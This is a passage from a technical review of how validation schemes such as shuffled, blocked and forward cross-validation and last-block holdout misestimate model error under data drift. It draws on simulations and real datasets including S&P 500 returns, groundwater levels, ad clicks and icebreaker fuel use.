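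Scores from a past season should be a better guide than recent ones if that season's conditions will return. Baranovski tried this on the flight delay data by giving weight only to rounds that tested on the same calendar month as the month to be predicted. This did no better than equal weights, and with 2,000 flights a month it did worse, because it used only one round in twelve. The details of the seemingly seasonal pattern did not repeat. The time of departure was the best predictor in 137 of 186 months. When another predictor took the lead, it usually stayed ahead for a month or two, and it led again in the same month a year later only 12% of the time.

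### Eleven kinds of series

Schnaubelt simulated jumps, cycles and random wandering, which the study by Hornung and colleagues left out. Each of his 1,000 replications per setting generated a series of 10,000 values, in which each value depended on between one and five earlier ones. The first 8,000 values served for training and validation, and the last 2,000 played the part of the future. The learners were a linear regression, a random forest and a small neural network, all with the five latest values as inputs. He compared eight validation schemes:

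- shuffled 10-fold cross-validation, a blocked version, and a blocked version with a gap of five values on either side of each test fold;
- a growing window, a rolling window, and a "rolling origin" that tests each model on everything from its cutoff to the end of the record;
- last-block validation on the latest 10% or the latest 30% of the data.

In the three schemes that move forward, the first model was trained on 40% of the data. Hornung and colleagues trained their first model on one season out of eight, which matters when comparing the results.

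Two of the eleven kinds of series had no drift. In the others, either the mean, the coefficients that link each value to earlier ones, or the variance of the noise changed over time. The coefficients changed by on the order of 10%. It is less clear how much the mean changed. Schnaubelt gives a typical movement of 0.1 both for a mean that jumps and for one that wanders, but the settings he lists for the jumps imply a movement of 1.

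The score is the share of variance that the model leaves unexplained. The table gives results for linear regression in percentage points of that share. The bias is the average of the score minus the error on the last 2,000 values, so a negative bias means the score is too optimistic on average. The typical miss is the root mean square of the same difference.

| What changes | Bias: shuffled | Bias: growing window | Bias: last 10% | Typical miss: shuffled | Typical miss: growing window | Typical miss: last 10% |
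|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Mean, in jumps | −10.2 | −1.1 | −0.7 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| Mean, wandering | −9.6 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| Coefficients, steady decline | −3.2 | −1.8 | −0.8 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Coefficients, in jumps | −1.9 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 13.4 | 11.2 | 8.5 |
| Coefficients, wandering | −3.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 9.7 |
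| Coefficients, in a wave | −0.7 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Noise variance, decline | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Noise variance, in jumps | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.6 |

When the coefficients jump or wander, the average bias is small but the typical error is large. The changes are about as likely to make a series more predictable as less, so the scores are too high for some series and too low for others, and the errors mostly cancel in the average. Because an analyst has only one series, a shuffled score that is off by 13 to 16 points in an unknown direction is worse than one that is reliably 3 points too low. Schnaubelt's own breakdown is consistent with this. Bias made up about half of the shuffled score's squared error under a steady decline, but less than a twentieth when the coefficients jumped or wandered.

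In both settings with a moving mean, shuffled cross-validation was the worst scheme for all three learners. For random forests, its typical error was 22.5 points when the mean jumped, compared with 16.8 for the growing window. Part of this gap comes from the larger variance of scattered test folds.

Cross-validation did best on series without drift and on series whose coefficients followed a wave. According to Schnaubelt, the distance between training and test data does not matter if the same conditions return, so forward schemes use less training data without any benefit. This agrees with the calculation for complete cycles, but it is unclear whether his series contained complete cycles. He drew the wave's frequency from between 1 and 5 and used it in a sine function, with time running from 0 to 1. Taken literally, this gives between a sixth and four-fifths of a cycle per series. If he measured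 the frequency in cycles, it gives one to five cycles.

Across all nine kinds of drift, the rolling origin had the best average rank for every learner, and shuffled cross-validation had the worst. The rolling origin tests on the newest values in every round, so they count more than older ones. The margins were modest. For linear regression, the average ranks out of eight were 4.2 for the rolling origin, 4.7 for the last 10% and 5.2 for shuffling.

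### Outdated models and series that become harder to predict

Schnaubelt explains his results with the approximation for R² quoted earlier, which he derives for a series that depends only on its latest value:

X_t = φ X_{t−1} + σε

where φ and σ change slowly and ε is noise with variance 1. A model trained on a stretch of the series has an estimate φ̂. If the coefficient at the time of the test is φ_v, the expected squared error is

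(φ_v − φ̂)² V + σ²

where V = σ²/(1 − φ_v²) is the variance of the series at that time. Averaged over training sets, the squared difference splits into the squared distance between φ_v and the average estimate, plus the variance of the estimate. Known results for slowly changing series give both. The average estimate is close to φ_m, the coefficient in the middle of the training period, with a correction b²μ/24. Here b is the share of the series that the training data cover, and μ measures how sharply the variance and covariance of the series bend over time. The variance of the estimate is about (1 − φ_m²)/n for n observations. Dividing by V and subtracting the result from 1 gives the earlier formula, now with the correction in its middle term:

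R² ≈ φ_v² − (φ_v − φ_m + b²μ/24)² − (1 − φ_m²)/n

Schnaubelt calls the middle term the bias induced by the evolution of the process. If only the noise variance changes, φ_v equals φ_m, which leaves just the correction, and that doesn't depend on the test date. He says this is why forward schemes have no advantage in those settings.

When coefficients decline steadily, however, as in the earlier example of φ falling from 0.8 to 0.6, the middle term contributes very little to the optimism. With a decline of 10% over the whole series, it accounts for only about a fiftieth. Schnaubelt attributes the optimism of every scheme in this setting to declining predictability.

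If so, the bias of each scheme should depend mainly on when its test data were recorded. The calculation below tests this using only the dates of the test data, and scales the result so that the shuffled bias matches.

| Scheme | Calculated bias | Simulated bias |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | −3.2 (matched) | −3.2 |
| Growing window | −2.1 | −1.8 |
| Rolling origin | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Last 30% | −1.4 | −1.5 |
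| Last 10% | −0.9 | −0.8 |

The agreement is close. The growing window is a little less optimistic than calculated, probably because its early models have less data.

### Strength and sample size

Schnaubelt then varied the speed of the steady decline, from 0 to 30% over the series. Below about 6%, all schemes except last-block validation had similar errors. Between about 6% and 18%, the growing window and the rolling origin were best. Above 18%, validation on the last 10% of the data was best. The bias grew almost in proportion to the speed of the decline, and fastest under shuffling. This matches the formula, in which the loss of predictability is proportional to a small change in φ, while the error from an outdated coefficient grows with the square of that change.

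He also varied the length of the series from 250 to 50,000 values, with the total decline fixed at 10%. Below about 2,000 values, cross-validation was the most accurate, especially the blocked version, because estimation error mattered more than drift. For longer series the forward schemes were better, and for the longest the last block was best. The error of the shuffled score levelled off at the size of its bias, because more data remove only the noise.

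Predicting whether the series would go up or down was less sensitive to drift, because moderate drift changes few of the predicted directions. Under a 10% decline, the typical miss on this classification task was 1.2 points for shuffling and 1.1 for the growing window. The decline had to reach about 15%, instead of 6%, before the schemes clearly differed.

### Stocks in the S&P 500

To test whether real data behave the same way, Schnaubelt used daily returns of all companies that belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large American stocks, between January 1990 and October 2015. Each of 1,000 replications used 250 random stocks over a random stretch of 1,240 trading days. The model's inputs were a stock's returns over 31 past periods, from one day to 240 days, and it predicted whether the stock would beat the median stock on a given day. Computing the inputs required the first 240 days, which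 left 250,000 observations per replication.

All eight schemes were too optimistic for all three learners. The table gives the bias in percentage points of the error rate.

| Learner | Shuffled | Blocked | Growing window | Rolling origin | Last 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| Random forest | −0.89 | −0.41 | −0.27 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Neural network | −0.43 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.15 |

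Testing on the last 10% of the data gave one of the smallest biases, but its scores varied the most, so the rolling origin had the smallest typical error. For the random forest, that error was 0.53 points, compared with 1.04 for shuffled cross-validation.

The difference between the schemes is 0.51 points, which is roughly 1% of the error estimate, not the figure of around 10% given in the paper's introduction. Models for this task predict correctly about 54% of the time, so their error rate is about 46%. But a coin flip is correct 50% of the time, so the models' advantage is only about 4 points. The difference between the schemes is about an eighth of that advantage, and the shuffled bias of the random forest is more than a fifth of it. For a trader who pays a fee on every transaction, an edge a fifth smaller than expected could easily turn a profit into a loss.

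Drift is probably not the only cause of the bias. A stock's return over the past 240 days is nearly the same on two consecutive days, so shuffling puts near-duplicates of the test inputs in the training folds. The random forest, which is best able to exploit these near-duplicates, had the largest bias with shuffled folds, and blocking halved it.

### The settings ranked

The last table compares the main cases using the café orders. Each case has twelve monthly blocks of training data and a noise variance of 100, and the calculations leave out estimation error. The level changes by 12 loaves in total unless the row gives another size. The rows are ordered from the case where the shuffled score is furthest below the true error to the one where it is above the true error. "Mean" is the model that always predicts the mean of its training orders.

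The order depends on the noise level as well as the drift. If the noise variance were 4 instead of 100, the shuffled score for a steady rise would be 60% too low just after training, rather than 18%. Three rows for the mean show the same steady rise and differ only in the horizon.

| Drift and model | Error wanted | Shuffled | Growing window | Last block | True error | Shuffled score off by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
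| Jump just after the data end; mean | Any later time | 100 | 100 | 100 | 244 | −59% |
| Steady rise; tree that splits on a flour price that then resets | Just after training | 100 | 101 | 101 | 232 | −57% |
| Steady rise; mean, frozen | Average over next year | 112 | 115 | 136 | 256 | −56% |
| Jump halfway through the last month; mean | Any later time | 106 | 107 | 172 | 232 | −54% |
| Steady rise; mean | Three months later | 112 | 115 | 136 | 181 | −38% |
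| Wave, only the busy half recorded; mean | Average over next half | 103 | 105 | 111 | 162 | −36% |
| Steady rise; tree that splits on the date, frozen | Average over next year | 100 | 101 | 101 | 154 | −35% |
| Jump after month 9; mean | Any later time | 127 | 133 | 196 | 181 | −30% |
| Noise variance rising from 70 to 130; even a perfect model | Just after training | 100 | 103 | 128 | 130 | −23% |
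| Steady rise; mean | Just after training | 112 | 115 | 136 | 136 | −18% |
| Weak steady rise of 0.3 loaves a month; mean | Just after training | 101 | 101 | 103 | 103 | −2% |
| Wave, several full cycles recorded; mean | Average over next cycle | 118 | about 118 | 101 to 135 | 118 | 0 |
| Jump after month 6; mean | Any later time | 136 | 145 | 143 | 136 | 0 |
| Feature drift only; correctly specified line | Any later time | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
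| Jump after month 3; mean | Any later time | 127 | 136 | 111 | 109 | +17% |

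## How large is the bias on real data, and does it change which model wins?

In a calculation or simulation, we know how the process will change. With real data we don't, so researchers measure the bias by holding out the newest data to stand in for the future. They apply each validation method to the earlier data, train the final model on all of that earlier data, and compare the model's error on the held-out data with each method's estimate.

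This yields only one future period per record. If that period happens to be unusually easy to predict, every method will seem to have overstated the error, so a result from a single data set reflects both bias and chance.

### Eleven methods on 174 series

A 2020 comparison on 174 real time series, from fields such as finance, energy and meteorology, favoured repeated holdout for series whose statistical properties change over time. *Validation strategies for deep learning-based groundwater level time series prediction* (Doll, Liesch and colleagues, 2026) later tested that advice on groundwater data.

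Repeated holdout picks a random point in the record, trains on a fixed-length stretch before it, tests on a shorter stretch after it, and repeats this at other random points. The 2020 comparison used 60% of the record for training and 10% for testing, with ten repetitions, so the random point always fell between 60% and 90% of the way through the record. Every test used fairly recent data and every model trained on the same length of history, unlike with a growing window.

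The comparison included ten other methods and three learners: a rule-based regression, a random forest and a penalised linear model. Each series had at least 500 values, and the last 30% served as future data. The models predicted each value from the values just before it. A statistical test classed 97 series as stationary and 77 as non-stationary.

On the non-stationary series, repeated holdout gave the most accurate estimates on average, followed by blocked cross-validation, and shuffled k-fold gave the least accurate. On the stationary series, blocked cross-validation was best. Shuffled k-fold did badly there too, so drift cannot be the only cause. Some of the models probably had correlated errors, which make k-fold too optimistic even without drift, as Bergmeir and colleagues' condition implies. No method was best on every series, and the rankings varied widely.

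Most of the methods overstated the error on average. The exceptions were shuffled k-fold, a variant of it that drops training points close to the test points, and two versions of prequential validation that move forward one observation at a time. The prequential versions were optimistic, which fits the earlier calculations. They update the model after every observation, but the final model in this comparison stayed frozen for the whole future period.

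These results look much milder than Hornung and colleagues' simulation, in which time-series cross-validation was far too optimistic under strong drift. One reason is the models' inputs. A model that takes the latest values as inputs can follow a moving level without being retrained. Suppose café orders rise by one loaf a month, and the bakery predicts that each month's average will equal the previous month's. The prediction is always one loaf too low, both in the record and afterwards, so no validation scheme gives a biased estimate of its error. A frozen model that predicts the past year's mean would miss by about 6 loaves at the start of the next year and 18 at the end. Hornung and colleagues' models didn't take past outcomes as inputs, so they were like the frozen model.

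Another reason is that a series can be non-stationary even when the rule linking each value to the last stays the same. For example, if each value equals the last one plus noise, the series wanders without limit. For a model with past values as inputs, this is feature drift, which does little harm if the model is correctly specified. The 77 non-stationary series probably include many such cases. The other 97 of the 174 series had no detectable drift, whereas almost every setting in the simulation did.

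Shuffled k-fold was optimistic in both the comparison and the simulation, but their results differed on last-block validation. In the comparison, a single holdout at the end of the record was less accurate than repeated holdout on both stationary and non-stationary series. When the bias is small, the noise of a single test block matters more, and repeating the test at several points in time averages out some of that noise.

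On 90 of the series, the methods' ranking stayed roughly the same as the record grew from 100 to 900 values. Schnaubelt's simulations had suggested that forward schemes overtake cross-validation, but only at about 2,000 values.

### Groundwater that rose, fell and rose again

Doll and colleagues used weekly groundwater levels from 100 wells in Brandenburg, Germany. The levels were stationary in half the wells and non-stationary in the other half. Two kinds of neural network predicted each level from the previous 52 weeks of weather, without using past groundwater levels, so they couldn't follow a moving level, like the models in Hornung and colleagues' simulation. If people start pumping more water from an aquifer, the same weather produces a lower level, which is label drift.

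The levels ran from the end of 1990 to the end of 2020, and the last fifth served as the future. Doll and colleagues compared three ways of estimating the error in that period: blocked cross-validation with five folds, repeated holdout with five repetitions, and last-block validation on roughly 2010 to 2014. The table gives the median distance between each estimate and the true error, in centimetres. Error here means root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared miss.

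| Wells | Network | Blocked cross-validation | Repeated holdout | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Convolutional | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Stationary | Recurrent | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Non-stationary | Convolutional | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Non-stationary | Recurrent | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Blocked cross-validation was at least as accurate as the other two methods in every row, including on the non-stationary wells, where the 2020 comparison had favoured repeated holdout. Last-block validation, the usual method in groundwater research, was the least accurate in three of the four rows. Over all the wells, its median estimate was 2 to 4 centimetres too high, while those of the other two methods were within about a centimetre of the true value.

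Much of this comes from the history of one well. Its water level peaked in the mid-1990s, fell until 2008, rose again within a few years and then slowly declined. The recurrent network predicted low levels well and high levels badly. The last block fell almost entirely in the second period of high levels, so its error was unusually large, and the estimate based on it missed the true error by 19 centimetres. Blocked cross-validation averaged over good and bad periods and missed by 3 centimetres. This is recurring drift. As in the café example with a yearly wave, the error in one phase of the cycle poorly predicts the error in the next.

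The evidence against last-block validation is weaker than it would be from 100 independent wells. The wells are all in Brandenburg and share much of the same weather, and their last blocks cover the same five years. If those years were exceptional, the last block would have failed at many wells for the same reason. The method might have done better with a different cut-off year.

These results also show a sign of optimistic bias. For non-stationary wells with large true errors, blocked cross-validation and repeated holdout tended to understate the error, while last-block validation tended to overstate it. Blocked cross-validation and repeated holdout, which average over the past, still gave good estimates for a typical well. Doll and colleagues did not test shuffled k-fold, so their study cannot show how much worse it would have been.

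### The same random split on two dates

The size of the bias can change from day to day. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, studied predictions of whether people click on adverts, using a log of 40 million adverts shown over ten days in October 2014. CTR is click-through rate, the share of adverts that people click on. The usual measure of such predictions is AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked advert above a randomly chosen unclicked one. AUC is 0.5 for random guesses and 1 for perfect ranking.

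Liu trained a logistic regression and two neural networks, DeepFM and DCN-v2, on five days of the log and tested them on each of the next four days. He then moved the training period forward by one day and repeated this. For comparison, he trained and tested the same models on a random split of all ten days. The table shows the AUC on the random split and on the day right after each training period.

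| Model | Random split | Sunday, after training on Tuesday to Saturday | Monday, after training on Wednesday to Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.7455 | 0.7320 | 0.7457 |
| DeepFM | 0.7570 | 0.7431 | 0.7562 |
| DCN-v2 | 0.7549 | 0.7408 | 0.7558 |

The random split overstated AUC by about 0.014 for all three models on the Sunday, but was accurate to within 0.001 on the Monday. Unequal training sets may explain part of this difference, since the random split had 4 million training rows, the Sunday models had 3.3 million and the Monday models had 3.9 million. But two and three days later, the random split overstated the AUC of the Monday models by between 0.009 and 0.019.

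A random split can also look pessimistic because some days are easier to predict than others. Log loss, another common measure, penalises a model more the less probability it gave to what happened. The logistic regression had a log loss of 0.399 on the random split and 0.373 on the Tuesday after the first training period. But people clicked on 15.2% of adverts that Tuesday, compared with about 17% over the ten days, and log loss is lower when clicks are rarer. Predicting each period's overall click rate for every advert would give a log loss of about 0.456 on the whole log and 0.427 on the Tuesday. The model's log loss was about 0.875 of this baseline in both tests, so it did equally well in relative terms.

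Advertisers also need accurate predicted probabilities, because they multiply them by the value of a click to decide how much to bid. Liu measured this accuracy with the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual click rates across groups of similar predictions. For the logistic regression, the error was 0.0051 on the random split, 0.0092 on the Sunday and 0.0097 on the Monday. So for the Monday, the random split estimated the model's ranking quality accurately but understated its calibration error by almost half.

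The two measures can disagree because a general change in the click rate makes every probability wrong without changing the order of the adverts. On the Monday, the logistic regression's average predicted click rate was 0.9 percentage points below the actual 18%. Lowering every prediction by the same amount would leave the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged.

The results for the neural networks were less clear. Liu trained each one three times with different random seeds. For the Sunday, the random split's calibration error ranged from 55% to 104% of the true one, so no general figure is possible. But with every seed, the random split gave the lower calibration error in at least 20 of the 24 combinations of model and test day.

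The calibration error did not grow steadily after training ended. After the first training period, the logistic regression's error was highest on the second day and lowest on the fourth. After the second training period, it was lowest on the third day and highest on the fourth. Ten days of clicks probably contain more day-to-day variation than lasting change, so the bias of a random split depended on which day came next. Judging by the Monday alone, a random split would have seemed safe for measuring AUC.

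### How much of the icebreaker result is drift?

The gap was by far the largest in these studies for the Coast Guard icebreaker, where Chittamuru and colleagues' tree models had an R² of almost 1 on a random split and below zero on a chronological one. The next table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in litres of fuel per hour for three of their models, including ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients.

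| Model | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 17 | 188 |
| XGBoost | 23 | 169 |
| Ridge regression | 77 | 65 |

Drift can produce such a reversal, and so can serial dependence alone. Suppose a ship's fuel use depends on its speed, on noise, and on an offset that stays the same throughout a voyage, which might come from the ship's load or the state of its hull. The offset varies between voyages with a standard deviation of 75 litres an hour, and the noise has a standard deviation of 17. All voyages, past and future, come from the same distribution, so nothing drifts.

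On a random split, a flexible model trains on other records from every voyage. If it can identify the voyage from its inputs, it learns the offset and has an error of 17. A linear model that cannot do this has an error of √(75² + 17²) = 77. The forest and the ridge regression had these errors on the random split. On a new voyage, the linear model's error is still 77. The flexible model applies the offset of the old voyage that looks most similar. If that offset is unrelated to the new one, its error is √(2 × 75² + 17²) = 107, so the linear model wins even though the process never changed.

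But the real tree models missed by 169 and 188, so dependence is probably not the whole explanation. Label drift probably didn't cause the rest. If the relation between speed and fuel had changed much, the ridge regression's error should have risen on the later records, but it was lower there than on the random split.

Feature drift is more likely. Chittamuru and colleagues tested the tuned models on a separate final period, in which the ship's draft, the depth of its hull below the water, was constant at just under six metres. Draft had taken several values in the training data and was among the three most influential inputs for both tree models, so they had learned distinctions that were useless in the final period. Their predictions were also poor when fuel use was low. Actual use fell to about 230 litres an hour, but XGBoost rarely predicted less than 400.

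A formula with three fitted coefficients (a multiple of speed cubed, plus a multiple of draft, plus a constant) had an error of 86 litres an hour in the final period, lower than that of every tuned tree model using the same measure of speed. The formula was too simple to memorise voyages, and the physics behind it still held.

Repeating the random split would not have revealed the problem, because every model's typical error varied by less than 0.1 litres an hour across ten random splits.

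### When the ranking survives

People often use validation to choose between models, and biased scores can still lead them to the right one. Suppose model A's true error is lower than model B's by d. A will have the lower validation error unless validation understates B's error by at least d more than it understates A's. A bias that is the same for every model therefore does not change the ranking.

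On the click data, the random split overstated the three models' performance on the Sunday by 0.0135, 0.0139 and 0.0141. These biases differed by at most 0.0006, while the smallest gap between two models was about 0.002, so the ranking didn't change. DeepFM came first, DCN-v2 second and the logistic regression last on both the random split and that Sunday. Over the eight test days, the order changed only once, when DCN-v2 beat DeepFM by 0.0001.

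But the bias was larger than the 0.011 gap between the best and worst models. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.7455 on the random split, higher than DeepFM's 0.7431 on the Sunday. Anyone who compares a new model tested on future data with published results from random splits could therefore reject the better model.

For the icebreaker, the random split understated the forest's typical error by about 170 litres an hour and overstated the ridge regression's by 12. It therefore ranked the forest first, although the ridge regression's true error was about 123 litres an hour lower. Shuffled cross-validation also ranked the café models wrongly, placing the flour-price tree above the yearly mean.

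Flexible models tend to have the larger bias because they are better at using close neighbours in the training data. In the S&P 500 study, too, the random forest's bias under shuffling was almost twice the logistic regression's. The click data may be an exception because even the best model, with an AUC of about 0.75, left most of the variation in clicks unexplained, and because the logistic regression was also flexible, with a separate coefficient for each of thousands of sites, apps and devices.

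*TabReD* is a broader test of how the split affects the ranking. It contains eight industrial data sets with timestamps, on subjects such as house prices, loan defaults, delivery times and the weather. Rubachev and colleagues split each data set three times by time and three times at random. They kept the training, validation and test sets the same size in both kinds of split, so unequal amounts of training data cannot explain the differences. They compared XGBoost with three neural networks: a simple one, the same network with a richer encoding of numerical inputs, and TabR, which bases its predictions on similar rows in the training data.

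Random splits gave better scores overall and changed how the models compared. XGBoost's lead over the neural networks was smaller on time-based splits in six of the data sets. Under random splits, TabR beat the simple network on two data sets and XGBoost on one. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that tree models may benefit from leakage over time, and that models like TabR do worse under drift because old rows become less useful for predicting new ones.

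The ranking changed only partly. On the full benchmark, with time-based splits throughout, XGBoost had an average rank of 2.9 among 18 methods, second only to an ensemble of neural networks. TabR, which had outperformed strong tree models on earlier benchmarks, had an average rank of 6.0. Drift may not be the only reason for TabR's weaker result, because the *TabReD* data sets also have more features, many of them redundant or noisy. Scores also varied more between random seeds on time-based splits, so a small lead was harder to establish.

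Validation can also misrank different settings of the same model. Chittamuru and colleagues tuned XGBoost with three validation schemes, none of which shuffled the data, and tested the chosen versions on the same final period. The version chosen with blocked cross-validation had an error of 161 litres an hour, compared with 90 for the version chosen with a growing window that left out its earliest rounds. The inputs, training data and test data were identical, so only the chosen settings differed.

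Part of this may be luck, since the search tried 25 combinations of settings and scored each on only three to five folds. The penalised linear models were much less sensitive to the choice of scheme, which changed their errors by less than 5 litres an hour, and tuning selected the same penalty for ridge regression every time. Ridge regression also beat XGBoost whichever scheme was used to tune XGBoost, so here the scheme affected the accuracy of the chosen tree model but not which type of model won.

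### When random validation picks good models

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found evidence against the rule these results suggest, that analysts should always validate on later data than they train on. They used the *TabReD* data sets and always tested on the newest data, but varied how they split the older data into training and validation sets. In such experiments, researchers use the validation set to decide when to stop training a neural network and which settings to use.

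Rubachev and colleagues trained on the earliest data and validated on the data just before the test period. When Cai and Ye split the older data at random instead, performance on the test data improved by an average of 2.17% across 11 methods. Their best time-based split improved it by 2.18%.

To find out why the original split did badly, they varied one thing at a time, using three of the methods.

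- **How late the training data end.** When the training set ran up to the start of the test period, with the same validation set, performance improved by 1.62%. The newest data are the most similar to the test data, and the original split had used them only for validation.
- **How far the validation data lie from the training data.** With the same training set, performance improved by 0.59% when this distance was closer to the distance between training and test data. A buffer does the same thing.

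The gain from recent training data was largest, at 2.19%, for a method that predicts from similar training rows. This makes sense because outdated rows directly distort its predictions. In the café example, a one-month delay roughly doubled the drift component of the model that averages the latest four months.

A random split keeps about as many new rows as old ones for training, so it avoids most of this delay. Its 2.17% gain does not show that a random validation set is good at choosing between models, because it may choose slightly worse settings and still give better results by training the models on newer data. The gain also does not show that the random validation scores were accurate, because Cai and Ye measured how well the chosen models did on the test data, not how close the validation scores were to those results.

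Cai and Ye's own split also trains on the newest data, but validates on older data, at about the same distance from the training data as the test set. This relies on the change between two periods being similar forward and backward in time. Their comparisons of the data at different dates support this for most of the data sets, but when the training set ended equally late, results were still 0.91% worse with older validation data than with newer. Cai and Ye attribute this mainly to data sets whose rows are unevenly spread over time. The drop was smaller than the 1.62% gain from newer training data. Thomas and colleagues' language models showed a similar asymmetry, with more excess loss on later text than on earlier text.

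The random split's advantage came with less stable results. It raised the standard deviation of the test scores by an average of 154% over the original split, compared with 17% for Cai and Ye's split. Two tree-based methods, XGBoost and LightGBM, account for much of the random split's average, with increases of 456% and 616%. Without them, the average increase is about 69%. The standard deviation barely changed for three of the neural networks. An analyst who trains one model once therefore takes a larger risk with a random split, at least with some methods.

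The choice of split also changed which method came first. With a random sample as validation data, TabM, an ensemble of neural networks, had the best average rank, at 2.75. With Cai and Ye's split, the tree-based CatBoost was best at 2.1, and TabM fell to 4.0. Both rankings come from the same future test data, so neither is based on inflated scores. The split changed how good the trained models were, and it helped some methods more than others.

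Retraining on all the data after choosing the settings removes much of the delay in the original split. Doll and colleagues used each validation method to find how long to train their groundwater networks, then retrained them for that long on everything before the test period. This lets the final model learn from the newest data even with last-block validation, though the number of training rounds that suited the smaller data set may not suit the larger one.

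## Which estimate should be used instead, and what does it cost?

No split of past data can show a change that has not begun, so any estimate depends on an assumption about how the process will change. Last-block validation assumes that next month will differ from the training data about as much as the latest block differs from the data before it. This is usually more plausible than the assumption behind shuffling, that next month will look like a random sample of the past year, but the last-block estimate is noisier.

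### The length of the block and the width of the buffer

Hornung and colleagues recommend last-block validation under drift, even though its estimate is noisy. For a large data set, they advise testing on only a small block at the end, because those cases are the most similar to what comes next. A small data set needs a larger block, or the estimate will be too noisy. They warn that a larger block biases the estimate upwards, because the model trains on fewer cases and its newest training cases are further from the end of the record.

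The effect of the test block's length depends on the model. Suppose a record of T months ends with a buffer of g months and a test block of b months, and café orders rise steadily. If the model averages all its training orders, the middle of the training data is (T + g)/2 months before the middle of the test block, however long the block is. If the model averages only the latest w months, the distance is w/2 + g + b/2, which grows with the block. The table gives the drift component for a bakery that has twelve months of café orders rising by one loaf a month and will use the model for three months without retraining it.

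| Last-block design | Mean of all orders | Mean of the latest four months |
|---|---|---|
| One-month block, no buffer | 36.1 | 6.3 |
| Three-month block, no buffer | 36.8 | 13.0 |
| Three-month block, three-month buffer | 57.0 | 43.0 |
| **True average over the next three months** | 57.0 | 13.0 |

For processes that change over time, Camacho (2025), in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, recommends making the gap between the training and test data equal to the period the model will run without an update. With a test block of the same length, this gives exactly the true error for the model that averages all orders. For the four-month model, it gives more than three times the true error, because it measures the error four to six months after training, when the bakery will already have retrained.

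The difference arises because, as in the simulation, a buffer also shortens the history of a model that uses all its data, while a model with a fixed training window keeps its full history. The fixed-window model's test block should start right after the training data and last as long as the model will stay in use. Both results assume steady drift, and neither design corrects for growing noise. If the noise variance rises by 1 a month, a three-month block understates the variance over the next three months by 3.

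After computing the score, the analyst should refit the model on all the data, including the test block. Otherwise, the bakery uses an older model than it needs to. In month 13, the drift component would then be 49 instead of 42 for the yearly mean, and 4.1 instead of 1.1 for the tree that splits on the date.

### How noisy is a small test block?

If a model's errors are normally distributed around zero with variance s, each squared error has a variance of 2s². The mean squared error over m test cases then has a standard error of s√(2/m), so its relative standard error is √(2/m). In Hornung and colleagues' simulation, the last block held an eighth of the data.

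| Observations | Cases in the last block | Relative standard error | Shuffled score is more accurate if its bias is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 or 13 | 40% | 37% |
| 500 | 62 or 63 | 18% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 125 | 13% | 12% |
| 3,000 | 375 | 7% | 7% |

The last column compares typical errors. Shuffled cross-validation tests on all n observations, so the relative standard error of its score is only √(2/n). The shuffled score has the smaller typical error when its relative bias is below √(2/m − 2/n).

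Under the simulation's label drift, the calculated shuffled score for the linear model was 34% too low with weak drift, 49% with medium-strong drift and 57% with strong drift. With these drifts, shuffling therefore gives the better estimate only when drift is weak and there are 100 observations, and then only slightly. It also gives the better estimate whenever it has no bias, for instance when nothing drifts.

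This comparison treats an estimate that is 30% too low as no worse than one that is 30% too high, but Hornung and colleagues note that optimistic estimates generally do more harm. The shuffled score is optimistic every time, whereas the last block's score can be wrong in either direction. An analyst who would lose a lot by deploying a bad model should prefer the last block even somewhat below the thresholds in the table.

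The formula also understates the noise when large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, for example, the relative standard error is √(5/m), or 20% with 125 cases instead of 13%. A classifier with a 10% error rate has a relative standard error of 27% on 125 cases, because only about a dozen of them are mistakes.

Noise also biases the score when the analyst uses the same block to choose a model. If ten equally good models had independent scores with a standard error of 13%, the best score would be about 20% too low on average. Scores on the same test cases are correlated, which reduces this bias but does not remove it. Camacho's first rule is therefore to keep the test data out of model selection as well as training.

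### More test blocks without older models

Repeated holdout reduces the noise by testing at several points in the record, but the drift component of its score is correct only if the final model trains on the latest data, over as many months as the tested models. With the settings of the 2020 comparison, each café model would train on 7.2 months of orders, and the drift component of the score would be 17.8. If the bakery's final model instead averages all twelve months, its drift component just after training is 36, about twice the estimate.

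The analyst can also extrapolate the scores of time-series cross-validation instead of averaging them. With a growing window, the café model's eleven expected scores rise from 101 to 136, and the true error in month 13 is 142. A straight line fitted to the eleven scores and extended by one round predicts 136, the same as the last score. But the line's prediction uses all 1,100 test orders, so its standard error is about 11, compared with 19 for the last score. It is therefore the better of the two estimates when the scores rise smoothly.

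An analyst should plot the scores before fitting a line. If café orders drop by 12 loaves after month 9, the expected scores are 100 for eight rounds and then 244, 217 and 196. The plot would show a jump followed by a recovery. The line predicts 208 for the next round, but the true error is 181, which is closer to the last score. For complex models it is also better to leave out the earliest rounds, because they overestimate the error and so flatten the line.

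### Plotting error against time since training

Scores in order show how the next round might go for a model that has just been trained. A frozen model also needs an estimate of how its error grows with age. To get one, the analyst can take the matrix of errors by training cutoff and evaluation period and average the cells that have the same gap between the two. *Drift Happens* calls the result a forgetting curve:

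F(gap) = the mean, over all cutoffs i, of the score of model i on period i + gap

The study plotted such curves for 21 neural networks that classified 37,921 American school portraits from 1905 to 2013 as male or female. Convolutional networks, which build their predictions from small local patterns, were near 90% accuracy at a gap of zero but declined fastest. At the widest gaps, the curves crossed and every model's accuracy was close to chance.

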